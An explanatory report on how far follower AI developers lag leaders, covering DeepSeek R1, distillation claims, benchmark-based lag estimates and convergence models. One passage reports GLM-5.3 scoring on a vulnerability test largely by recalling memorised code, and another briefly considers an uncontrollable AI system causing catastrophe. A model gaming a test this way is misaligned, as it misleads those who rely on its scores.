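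DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model on 20 November 2024 and released R1 on 20 January 2025. It published the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them, along with a paper describing the method in detail.

DeepSeek began with V3, a general model it had released in December. It gave V3's base version mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers, and had it attempt each one several times. Simple rules scored every attempt, mainly on whether the final answer was right. The training then made above-average attempts more likely, with a weight for each of

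A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

where r is the attempt's score and the mean and standard deviation come from all attempts at the same problem. If 4 attempts out of 16 are right and score 1 while the others score 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Comparing attempts with each other removes the need for a second large model to judge how well the first is doing, which saves compute.

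DeepSeek did not show the model how to reason at this stage. Its score on the AIME, a hard American mathematics contest for school pupils, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek then added worked examples and further rounds of training to make the answers more readable. The finished R1 scored 79.8%, compared with 79.2% for the full version of o1, released in December.

The DeepSeek-R1 paper described two approaches that had failed, so other researchers could avoid them. DeepSeek did not release its training data or code, but anyone who could run R1 had a trained model at the level of OpenAI's o1. Skilled readers also had most of the method, though they still needed a base model as good as DeepSeek-V3 to get the same results.

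The widely quoted training cost of about $5.6 million comes from DeepSeek's report on V3, published before R1 was released. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying the total chip-hours used in training by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

| Stage of V3's training | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.33 million |
| Extending the length of text it can handle | 119,000 | $0.24 million |
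| Training after that | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.58 million |

The total omits the training that turned V3 into R1. DeepSeek put the cost of that training at a further $294,000 in the version of the R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025. The total also omits salaries, data and, as DeepSeek said in the V3 report, all the earlier research and trial experiments.

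Renting chips by the hour also doesn't cost the same as owning a cluster. DeepSeek used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, which would have cost about $60 million at an assumed $30,000 each, not counting buildings, networks and power. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, estimated in *DeepSeek Debates* (2025) that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion in total. DeepSeek has not confirmed this estimate.

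Just under $6 million is roughly what a team would pay for compute if it already had the method, the code, the data and a cluster to rent. Building the capacity to discover the method costs tens or hundreds of times more, while a user who only wants the model can download it for free and pay to run it. An analyst who cites $5.6 million as the price of matching OpenAI is counting one successful run and leaving out the rest of the research programme.

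OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. DeepSeek told *Nature*'s reviewers that it had not trained R1 on reasoning from OpenAI's models, although V3 had learned from web pages that contained some AI-generated text. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, which makes direct copying less likely, but answers alone can still be useful for training. OpenAI's disclosures in September 2024 probably also helped, because DeepSeek learned from them that the effort would pay off.

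### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to meet every condition in a list, where each condition involves at most three variables. Trying every possibility takes about 2ⁿ steps, and known algorithms reduced this only to about 2ᶜⁿ, for a constant c less than 1. The hypothesis was that c could not be brought arbitrarily close to zero. Anthropic estimates that more than 800 papers assumed it.

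OpenAI's model found a faster algorithm on 16 October 2026, and the company checked the proof by computer the next day, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. OpenAI announced on 26 October that the result refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Within hours, Anthropic announced that its own model had also refuted the hypothesis on 16 October, according to Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*.

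Because both models finished ten days before either company published, neither can have worked from the other's paper. Geekweek calls the two proofs almost identical, but the algorithms differ in ways that affect their speed. The same-day discoveries suggest that a leading company cannot count on being the only one with a result when another company has a model of similar strength. They are weaker evidence about how fast a follower could catch up, since both companies were already at the frontier and had good reason to try their newest models on famous problems.

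Other researchers were able to use the result almost at once. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 30 October 2026) calculates how large a problem has to be before Anthropic's algorithm beats older ones. For counting solutions when there are as many conditions as variables, Majdoddin lowered the threshold from 2³³⁸⁵⁸ conditions to about 2⁴²⁰, which is still far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. He worked alone, directing two Claude models that searched for proofs, wrote code and drafted the text.

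In November, *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle and Subercaseaux, 2026) extended the speed-up from 3-SAT to a much broader class of computations. When the number of conditions grows in proportion to n, the paper gives a running time for 3-SAT of 2 raised to a multiple of n/√(log n). This exponent shrinks relative to n, which the hypothesis ruled out, but it does so extremely slowly. Doubling the reduction in the exponent from a factor of 4 to a factor of 8 requires n to rise from 2¹⁶ to 2⁶⁴.

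*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows how to rebuild many of the affected results on a weaker hypothesis from 1990. The new algorithms are too slow to refute that hypothesis, which rules out only algorithms whose exponent grows like n to a power below 1.

None of this follow-up work required the models that made the discovery. A proof contains the whole result, and in this case the algorithm too, so anyone with enough training can check it and build on it. Finding the proof was much harder. At least one leading expert, Ryan Williams of MIT, had publicly doubted the hypothesis for years and already suspected that a faster algorithm might exist, but the first two refutations came from companies with unreleased models.

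In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, the mathematician Yuen describes trying GPT-5.5 on an open problem from Yuen's 2016 paper. The model made little progress, and about a month later OpenAI had a solution that started from the same paper. One attempt by a busy expert is weak evidence about the limits of a public model, but it shows that access to a good model and deep knowledge of a problem may not be enough to solve it.

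In The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis with Russell Impagliazzo, said that publishing a proof does not give others equal access to the tools that produced it. Impagliazzo added that people who solve a problem usually share the thinking behind it, which is often more valuable than the solution. When a model solves the problem, he said, the closest substitute for that thinking is access to the model.

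For policymakers, the case is a warning against judging replicability by how quickly a result spreads. If the output had been a new kind of cyberattack, publication would have made it available to everyone within days, but still only two companies would have been able to find the next one.

### How much distillation explains Chinese progress

American officials have made increasingly strong claims about distillation. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, described coordinated campaigns that used tens of thousands of proxy accounts to extract capabilities from American models, according to ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems*. In September three US security agencies issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of industrial-scale distillation, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory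 names six Chinese AI firms*.

Distillation could be widespread without explaining Chinese progress. A US official told Reuters in November that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and both sides have an interest in the answer, since the official's account supports tighter restrictions and the other account defends the developers' reputation.

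At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, NDTV reported, but they made no firm commitments. A research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai describes the American accusations as an extension of an older narrative about Chinese intellectual property theft. None of this addresses how much the companies gained from distillation, which can be both standard practice and a breach of a supplier's terms even if it contributed little.

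Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which show that the practice is common. In one case from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples for training an Alibaba model. A former Alibaba engineer said the practice appeals to developers who are short of compute because they can pay for one expensive query and reuse the answer many times. But the examples that Reuters describes mostly concern small models or narrow skills, so they provide little evidence about how Moonshot trained Kimi K3.

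*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes about 16 million exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. If each contained 2,000 tokens, they would total 32 billion tokens. DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion, more than 450 times as many. By this rough estimate, distilled text could not have supplied most of such models' knowledge, even if Anthropic detected only a tenth of the copying.

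Training on another model's answers could still have supplied much of the models' reasoning skill, which developers add later with far less data. DeepSeek tested this on a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, which scored 47% on the AIME after reinforcement learning alone and 72.6% when trained instead on answers from DeepSeek's R1. That training used about 800,000 examples, well within reach of the campaigns Anthropic described.

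The experiment shows how much a small model can gain from a stronger teacher, but not where the teacher's ability came from. DeepSeek concluded that going beyond the existing level might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. Sunny Cheung, a Jamestown Foundation fellow who analysed more than 60 Chinese military papers, likewise said that teaching a model the reasoning behind an answer is much harder than getting the right output, according to TechRadar's *Chinese military reportedly uses American AI models to train its defense systems*.

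Kimi K3 is harder to explain mainly by distillation. In July 2026 it matched or beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on some tests while using far less computing power, DW reported. A model trained only to imitate another would usually fall somewhat short of it. Moonshot may have tuned K3 to those tests, or trained it on the combined outputs of several other models, but it must at least have pretrained a very large model and run it efficiently. DeepSeek's published methods are further evidence of original work, because American developers could read and use them too.

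Distillation has probably made Chinese reasoning models cheaper and better, and it may explain a large part of the gains in small models. The evidence does not show that it is the main reason for progress in China's most advanced models. Nobody outside the companies can reliably estimate what percentage of the progress came from distillation, because that would require training the same large model with and without the copied data.

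Followers would also keep benefiting from past distillation even if an effort to stop it succeeded. Once a follower has a strong model, it can use that model's outputs to train the next one. Anyone can train on the outputs of an open-weight model such as Kimi K3 without an account that an American company could close.

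## How far behind the followers are

Outsiders can use benchmark scores to estimate how long a follower needed to match a leader's earlier model, however it did so. The standard method finds the first date on which a leader's public model scored at least as high as the follower's model did at release. The time between that date and the follower's release is the lag at release.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applies this method to the Progress Index, a scale the testing firm Artificial Analysis designed to compare models over time. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September 2026, and Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, so the lag at release was 64 days.

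The lag then grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. By 3 December it was 93 days. The average lag is therefore longer than the lag at release. If a follower releases a model every four months, and each is two months behind when it appears, the lag grows from two months to six before the next release and averages four.

The frontier moves in steps, so a small difference in score can change the lag by months. Suppose the best closed model scores 150 from January until April, when a new one scores 158. By the standard method, an open model that scores 151 in July is three months behind, while one that scores 149 is six months behind. Yet the model that scores 151 barely beats the January model and is well short of the April one.

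For these reasons the lag varies a lot from release to release. yaroslavvb puts it at 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. Extrapolating from such a series is risky. In June, Dborin used such an extrapolation in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* to predict that the lag would reach zero on what turned out to be the day Raschka found it to be 93 days.

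### Estimates from 2026

Epoch AI averages the lag over time instead of looking only at release dates. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, and the gap averaged 8 points on Epoch's capabilities index.

Epoch AI uses a lenient test for whether an open model has caught up with a closed one. It refits the index many times on randomly redrawn benchmark scores, and the open model passes if it beats the closed one in at least 5% of these trials. If the open model needed the higher central estimate to pass, the lag would be six months. This longer lag fits the 8-point gap better, because the frontier takes about seven months to gain 8 points at its recent pace of 14 points a year.

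Two government bodies have published their own estimates of the gap. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks covering cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

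Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a cybersecurity version of Epoch AI's index. Mozilla fitted a trend to METR's time horizons, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. *How far behind are open models?* draws on about 110 results from 17 benchmarks.

| Date | Source | Measure | Who is compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
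| May | CAISI | Nine benchmarks in five fields | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | About 8 months |
| May | Epoch AI | Epoch Capabilities Index | Best open and closed models, daily average | 4 months |
| May | *How far behind are open models?* | 17 benchmarks | Open and closed models | 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |
| July | AISI | Hacking tasks and simulated attacks | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and closed models | 4 to 7 months (6 to 10 for most of 2025) |
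| September | Mozilla | METR's time horizon | Open and closed models | 4.4 months |
| October | Barry | Cybersecurity index | GLM-5.3 and closed models | 6 to 7 months |
| December | Raschka | Progress Index | Major open releases since 2024 | Mostly 2 to 6 months at release, 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro |

Mozilla's figure agrees with Epoch AI's, but Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy.

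The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so people often quote the lag between open and closed models as if it were the lag between China and the United States. American open models are further behind than Chinese ones. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, came out on 1 December with a lag of 175 days.

### Why the estimates differ

Much of the disagreement remains even when everyone tests the same model. DeepSeek released V4 Pro on 24 April 2026, and its measured lag ranges from two to eight months, depending on the test.

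| Test of DeepSeek V4 Pro | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks that DeepSeek chose | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI's simulated network attack | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| CAISI's benchmarks | GPT-5 | About 8 months |

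Some tests are saturated, so they no longer separate the models. On three mathematics contests in CAISI's set, V4 Pro scored 96% or 97%, and GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best public model, scored between 96% and 100%. But on PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite command-line programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked the ones that made V4 Pro look weak.

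On CAISI's combined scale, V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12 times V4 Pro's. On a task where V4 Pro has a 50% chance of success, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

AISI's two results for V4 Pro differ because long attacks require more than individual hacking skills. The short tasks cover skills such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. AISI's main simulated attack has 32 steps across a corporate network of about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that an expert would need 20 hours. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was four months behind on the short tasks and almost seven on the long attack. AISI gives the long attacks less weight because it has fewer of them, and it can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long plan.

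Followers usually look weaker on private tests. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its Intelligence Index so that 60% of it is based on private questions or hidden answers. The gap between the best closed and open models grew from 3 points to 12. The firm also changed the tasks, so secrecy may not explain all of the increase. K3.1 Pro scored highest of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, but scored only 34% on a related test of scientific research, where GPT-6 Astra scored 63%.

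Private tests matter because a model's training data may include public ones. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes an experiment by the security firm Irregular, which planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code that the model recalled from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that has memorized the original program can spot what changed without understanding the flaw.

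Irregular had also seen memorisation in closed models, so it inflates scores for both open and closed models. It makes followers look closer to the leaders only if it raises the followers' scores more. Epoch AI thinks it may, because open developers seem to tune their models more aggressively to public benchmarks.

At least one new test, however, shows that open models can do well on unfamiliar problems. The Israeli firm A Security built web applications with planted flaws that no model could have seen before. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws per run, and GLM-5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash each found 86%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. Each application had 14 flaws, so DeepSeek led by only one. The firm tested models from Google, xAI and OpenAI but none from Anthropic, so the test is weak evidence about the frontier.

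The size of the gap also depends on which release date is used. When Artificial Analysis published its new index on 27 October, K3.1 Pro was 12 points behind the leader, but customers could not yet download it. The best models that anyone could download were 26 points behind. The date a model first becomes available is better for judging how good its developer is, while the date its weights are released is better for judging when criminals could run it without supervision.

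Developers' own tests tend to make their models look better than they are. According to scaling01, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published with Kimi K3 in July, and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Raschka's method puts K3 95 days behind when its weights came out, and Interconnects' *Kimi K3* suggests three to five months. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, guesses six months, partly because K3 probably does better on benchmarks than in practice. Moonshot also ran K3 at maximum effort, which lets a model reason for longer at greater cost. The effort setting can affect scores more than months of progress do. On the new Artificial Analysis index, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 at its lowest setting and 58 at its highest.

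Four to eight months is a better working estimate of the followers' lag in general capability than two to four. The shorter figures come mainly from public tests and from comparisons made on release days, when the gap looks smallest. AISI's and Barry's results support a similar range for hacking.

In late November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Intelligence Index and K3.1 Pro scored 47, a gap of 18 points, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. The article also cites a forecast that the lag could reach nine months.

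### Who can run a large open model

Some people who download a published model can do more with it than others, because the largest models need expensive hardware. Moonshot distributes Kimi K3 in a compressed format of about 1.56 terabytes. Mozilla's recommended setup includes at least 64 AI chips. The developers of vLLM, a popular program for running models, call for at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and for several machines to handle heavy traffic. Mozilla acknowledges in its report that most people who have the weights can't run them.

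Smaller open models are considerably weaker. In Mozilla's comparison, the best one that fits on a single server scores 10 points below the top model, and the best one that fits on a single chip scores 23 points below. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year. A hobbyist with one graphics card may therefore be up to a year behind, while the best open model is only a few months behind.

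People without the hardware can pay a hosting company to run the model, often cheaply. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. But a host can monitor its customers and cut them off, so anyone who wants to avoid this has to own or rent a suitable cluster.

A small company or a well-funded criminal group can afford to rent eight chips, so hardware costs do little to stop them from running one private copy. Those costs matter much more to anyone who wants thousands of copies, for example to automate research or serve a whole country. If catching up means running that many copies, only governments and companies with large data centres catch up when a model like K3 comes out.

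### Models the leaders have not released

All these estimates measure the lag from the date a leader makes a model public, although the leader may have been using it internally for months. A method that counts only generally released models would also exclude the restricted Claude Mythos Preview and measure from the date a comparable model went on sale.

Followers also keep models to themselves for a while, which has the opposite effect. The two delays combine as

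true lag = measured lag + leader's delay − follower's delay

If the leader used its model privately for three months before releasing it and the follower did so for one month, a measured lag of four months means the follower reached that level six months after the leader.

The measured lag is too short when leaders hold models back for longer than followers do, as they probably usually do. Leading companies have safety tests to finish and commercial reasons to keep their best systems private, whereas followers gain customers and attention by publishing quickly. Epoch AI says its own estimate may be too low because some models are unreleased and because followers do worse on private tests.

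There is direct evidence that the leaders have stronger models than those they have released. While studying Anthropic, METR saw scores for the company's unreleased models. Mowshowitz points out that the perplexity figures OpenAI published in November show a further improvement from GPT-6.2 to the company's next internal model. Neither company has said when outsiders will be able to use these models, so nobody can yet calculate how much the models would add to the lag.

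How much the error matters depends on the decision. A hospital choosing a supplier can ignore models it cannot buy, but a government worried that a company will use AI to speed up its own research should care mainly about internal models. For that purpose, even an eight-month estimate of the lag may be too low.

### From past lags to the next breakthrough

None of the 2026 estimates of the lag exceeds ten months, and most are under eight. Well-funded followers have repeatedly matched the general level of public models within months. A plan that depends on a released capability staying exclusive for two years therefore contradicts the available evidence.

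Matching a general level is easier than matching every part of a breakthrough, because a follower can make up for weakness in one skill with strength in others. On Raschka's index, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, counting from OpenAI's release of o1-preview. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* tracked the same advance on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, where neither R1 nor the Chinese models that followed it had matched o1 after 11 months.

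The spread of advanced hacking skills is a more recent example. AISI warned in July that its figures did not predict whether open models would match the large jumps Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 provided partial evidence in September. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it could build complete exploits by itself, an ability Anthropic had first announced with Mythos Preview five months earlier.

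Zhipu had reproduced the same kind of skill, but may not have reached the same level. Barry's estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag would make GLM-5.3 about as capable as closed models from around the time Mythos Preview was announced, or somewhat earlier. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that rivals are close behind and have weaker safeguards, but CAISI also called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

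Followers stayed this close while they could distil the leaders' public models, read about new methods and obtain at least some advanced chips. If a leader kept its next breakthrough entirely in-house, followers could not distil the resulting model. The shortage of chips would also matter more if the breakthrough depended on far more compute. The measured lags are therefore weak evidence of how long such a breakthrough would take to copy.

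## Whether the gap will close or widen

The same lag in months leaves a follower further behind in capability when progress is faster. If a follower is L months behind and the time horizon doubles every d months, the leader's horizon is 2^(L/d) times as long as the follower's. With a four-month lag, the leader's horizon is about 1.5 times as long if horizons double every seven months, which was METR's original estimate, and about 2.2 times as long if they double every 3.5 months, which is close to the recent rate. To keep the ratio at 1.5 as the doubling time fell from seven months to 3.5, the follower would have had to cut its lag to two months.

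The same arithmetic applies to claims that followers are getting faster. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and measure how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each era. The time roughly halved twice, from about 17 months to 8.5 and then to 4.8. But the average interval between frontier releases also fell, from 213 days to 120 and then to 51. Open models therefore took about 2.4, 2.2 and 2.9 release intervals to catch up, so by that measure they did not get faster.

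Recent releases may be smaller steps than earlier ones, so the number of releases is an uneven measure of the delay. The delay shrank from about 2.6 doublings of the time horizon in the first era to 1.3 in the third. Followers have probably gained ground, but by less than the fall in months suggests.

### Why unequal developers can converge

A lead in compute matters less over time if extra compute brings diminishing returns. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare a company whose training spending grows 3.6-fold each year with a small developer that always spends $1,000. They call the small developer's models "meek". Each year, both developers get chips that do 1.4 times as much per dollar and algorithms that achieve 2.8 times as much with each calculation. Effective compute, which counts both improvements, therefore grows about fourfold a year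 for the small developer and 14-fold for the company.

The argument then uses an estimate of how a model's loss falls with effective compute C:

L = 1.7 + 1070 / C^0.155

Loss cannot go below 1.7, and halving the part above that floor takes almost 90 times as much compute. The company pulls ahead at first, while reducing loss still takes relatively little compute. With these numbers, its advantage peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks as both developers approach the floor. With an older estimate of the exponent, 0.057, the peak comes after nine or ten years, so it is much less certain when the advantage will peak than that it will eventually shrink.

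The gap closes faster for people who only want to run a model. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the cost of running a given capability falls ninefold a year, so a fixed budget soon pays for the best model available. Price data supported this part of the argument, because cheap models were catching up with the best ones on a test of general knowledge. Their evidence on training was inconclusive, and the gap between open models of a fixed size and the best models looked constant or even growing.

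Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, extend the argument from loss to any measure of performance. Let P(C) be a model's performance at effective compute C, where P is smooth and never falls as C rises. The leader and follower both start at C₀. The leader's compute grows by a factor of b each year and the follower's by a factor of a, with b > a > 1. The question is whether

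P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀)

goes to zero as the number of years t increases. If P has an upper limit, it always does, because both developers approach the same limit. If P has no upper limit, the gap closes only if P grows more slowly than log log C, meaning that P(C) / log log C goes to zero. This second result requires P to grow regularly: its slope against log log C must eventually only rise or only fall.

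Log log C is the boundary because the gap between the leader's and follower's compute stops growing only after taking the logarithm twice. After one logarithm, the gap still grows by the same amount every year. After the second, it settles at a constant, log(log b / log a). Log log C grows very slowly. With natural logarithms, raising compute from 10¹⁰ to 10²⁰ adds only 0.7. Almost any measure that people care about and that has no upper limit grows faster than that, so the leader keeps its advantage.

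Suppose that effective compute, C, grows tenfold a year for the leader and threefold for the follower, and that both start at C = 1. The table compares the score 1 − C^(−0.3), which has a maximum of 1, with log₁₀ C, which has no upper limit.

| Years | Leader's score | Follower's score | Gap in score | Gap in log₁₀ C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 1.05 |
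| 5 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.16 | 2.61 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 5.23 |

Measured by the limited score, the gap peaks after about two years and almost disappears after ten. Measured in log₁₀ C, it grows by about 0.52 every year. Because the leader gains exactly one unit of log₁₀ C a year, the last column also shows how many years the follower lags behind. After ten years, the follower is more than five years behind but scores nearly as well as the leader.

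Fogelson and colleagues estimate that a developer with a fixed budget advances at 55% of the leader's speed, so it falls more than five months further behind each year. If it had matched GPT-4 in March 2023, it would now be about 20 months behind. But the best open-weight models are mostly less than eight months behind, presumably because companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek keep spending more and copy what they can. The meek-models argument therefore applies better to small developers than to the leading Chinese ones.

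### How the choice of measure changes the answer

The gap between two developers' models can narrow on one measure while it widens on another. Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with METR's time horizon, assuming that it doubles every seven months and that a fixed-budget developer starts level with the leader at GPT-4's release. Under their formula, the leader's advantage on one-hour tasks peaks at about 34 percentage points in late 2026 and falls to about 3 points by 2033. Over the same years, the ratio of the leader's time horizon to the other developer's grows from about 6.5 to more than 200.

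An engineer who gives an agent one-hour tasks and checks each result will eventually see little difference between the two models, but one who wants to hand over the longest possible project will see a growing difference. This is because small errors compound over long tasks. If a task consists of independent steps and the model fails each with a small probability ε, it has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 0.69/ε steps. Halving the error rate doubles that number of steps, even when the success rate on a single step only rises from 99% to 99.5%.

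Reliability raises the same problem. A model that succeeds 99% of the time is less than one percentage point behind one that succeeds 99.9% of the time, but it fails ten times as often. A company that runs a million tasks a week would have to catch 10,000 failures instead of 1,000. If that difference matters to the company, converging benchmark scores don't show that the two models are becoming interchangeable.

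### Danger thresholds and contests

Some dangers depend on whether a model can do one particular thing, such as guiding a novice through the key steps of making a known pathogen. If that requires a score of 0.9 in the example above, the leader reaches it after 3.3 years and the follower after 7. If it requires 0.99, they take 6.7 and 14 years. A follower will eventually cross any fixed threshold below the measure's upper limit if its effective compute keeps growing, so slowing it down only delays the crossing.

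Gundlach and colleagues call the period before small developers catch up a "governance window", in which a few organisations can study a capability and design safeguards for it. The window is longer for harder capabilities, but real followers may close it in months instead of years. It helps only if someone uses it to reduce the eventual danger, for instance by improving the screening of synthetic DNA orders.

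In a contest, relative position matters. A standard model of competitive games gives each player a strength and sets the chance that player 1 beats player 2 at

s₁ / (s₁ + s₂)

In several board games, strength grows as a power of compute. Suppose that in the example, strength is C^0.3, where C is compute. Against a fixed opponent of strength 1, the leader wins 97% of the time after five years and the follower 84%. After ten years, they win 99.9% and 96% of the time, so the difference almost disappears. But when they play each other, the leader's advantage grows. It wins 59% of the time after one year, 86% after five and 97% after ten. Chess shows both effects. A cheap smartphone can now beat any human champion, but it would still lose to a stronger chess program.

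Cybersecurity involves both kinds of danger. An attacker with last year's model needs only a fixed level of skill to break into a hospital with outdated software. A bank that checks its code with the newest model is competing with attackers, and it is protected for as long as that model stays ahead of theirs. A growing lead at the frontier therefore helps the hospital only if the hospital gets the better tools and installs the repairs. Fogelson and colleagues also warn that attack and defence may depend on different skills, so knowing that both will spread is not enough to tell which side will gain.

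Convergence could likewise raise or lower the risk of losing control of AI. Every additional developer at the frontier adds risk if a single uncontrollable system is enough for a catastrophe, but having more well-behaved systems may help if many of them can contain a dangerous one.

### Why a lead might compound

The convergence results assume that all developers share progress in algorithms. A leader that uses its AI to speed up its own research and keeps the resulting methods private could improve its algorithms faster than anyone else. Fogelson and colleagues point out that limited measures still converge eventually if some progress is shared, but convergence could take much longer.

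*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that for acceleration to sustain itself without more staff or compute, each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them imply a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, and that figure has been rising. Over 14 points, a normal year's progress, productivity would multiply by about 7 at 15% per point and by about 3.3 at 9%.

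A lead can grow even if the feedback stays below this threshold. If each point of model quality raises research productivity by 9%, a leader whose internal model is 8 points better than the follower's gets about twice the research productivity from AI. When the follower can use the leader's public model for research, its disadvantage depends only on the gap between that model and the leader's internal one. With a gap of 3 points, the leader's advantage falls to about 30%. The leader can therefore widen its lead by keeping its best model in-house instead of selling access to it.

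METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled is the best evidence that this process may have started. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes from METR's findings that Anthropic has probably crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

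If acceleration compounds, even a short lag could become decisive. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* describes a scenario in which near-superintelligent systems increase the supply of research talent a thousandfold, but progress becomes only 25 times as fast because experiments still need chips. At that speed, a four-month lag would equal more than eight years of progress at the old pace.

Private methods might also preserve a lead, but the evidence for this is weaker. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Some companies used compute up to 61 times as efficiently as small developers did. At the frontier, however, compute accounted for 80–90% of performance. The top model's training compute grew almost 5,000-fold over the period, a much larger gain than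 any developer got from private methods.

The study relies on outside estimates of the compute behind many closed models. It also excludes reasoning models, so it provides little evidence about the reinforcement learning that has driven much of the progress since. Anthropic evidently thinks its current methods are worth hiding, given how much it redacted from METR's report.

Compute may give the leader an advantage in algorithms too. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and with the older design it replaced. The older design needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. The researchers extrapolated to the scale of notable models in 2023 and estimated that most of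 the gains from the switch amounted to a 352-fold saving in compute.

If other important ideas behave like this, a rich developer gets more from them than a poor one, even when both read the same paper. A poor developer may also discard a good idea because it looks unimpressive in a small experiment. But the largest models in these experiments had only about 29 million parameters, and the 352-fold figure depends on extrapolating the trend far beyond that size.

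Money can strengthen all of these effects. A better model earns more revenue, which pays for more chips, which make the next model better. Cunningham and colleagues think this loop is clearly already operating in AI companies. The loop resembles one route to lasting dominance in Sytsma's simulations.

### Why a lead might erode

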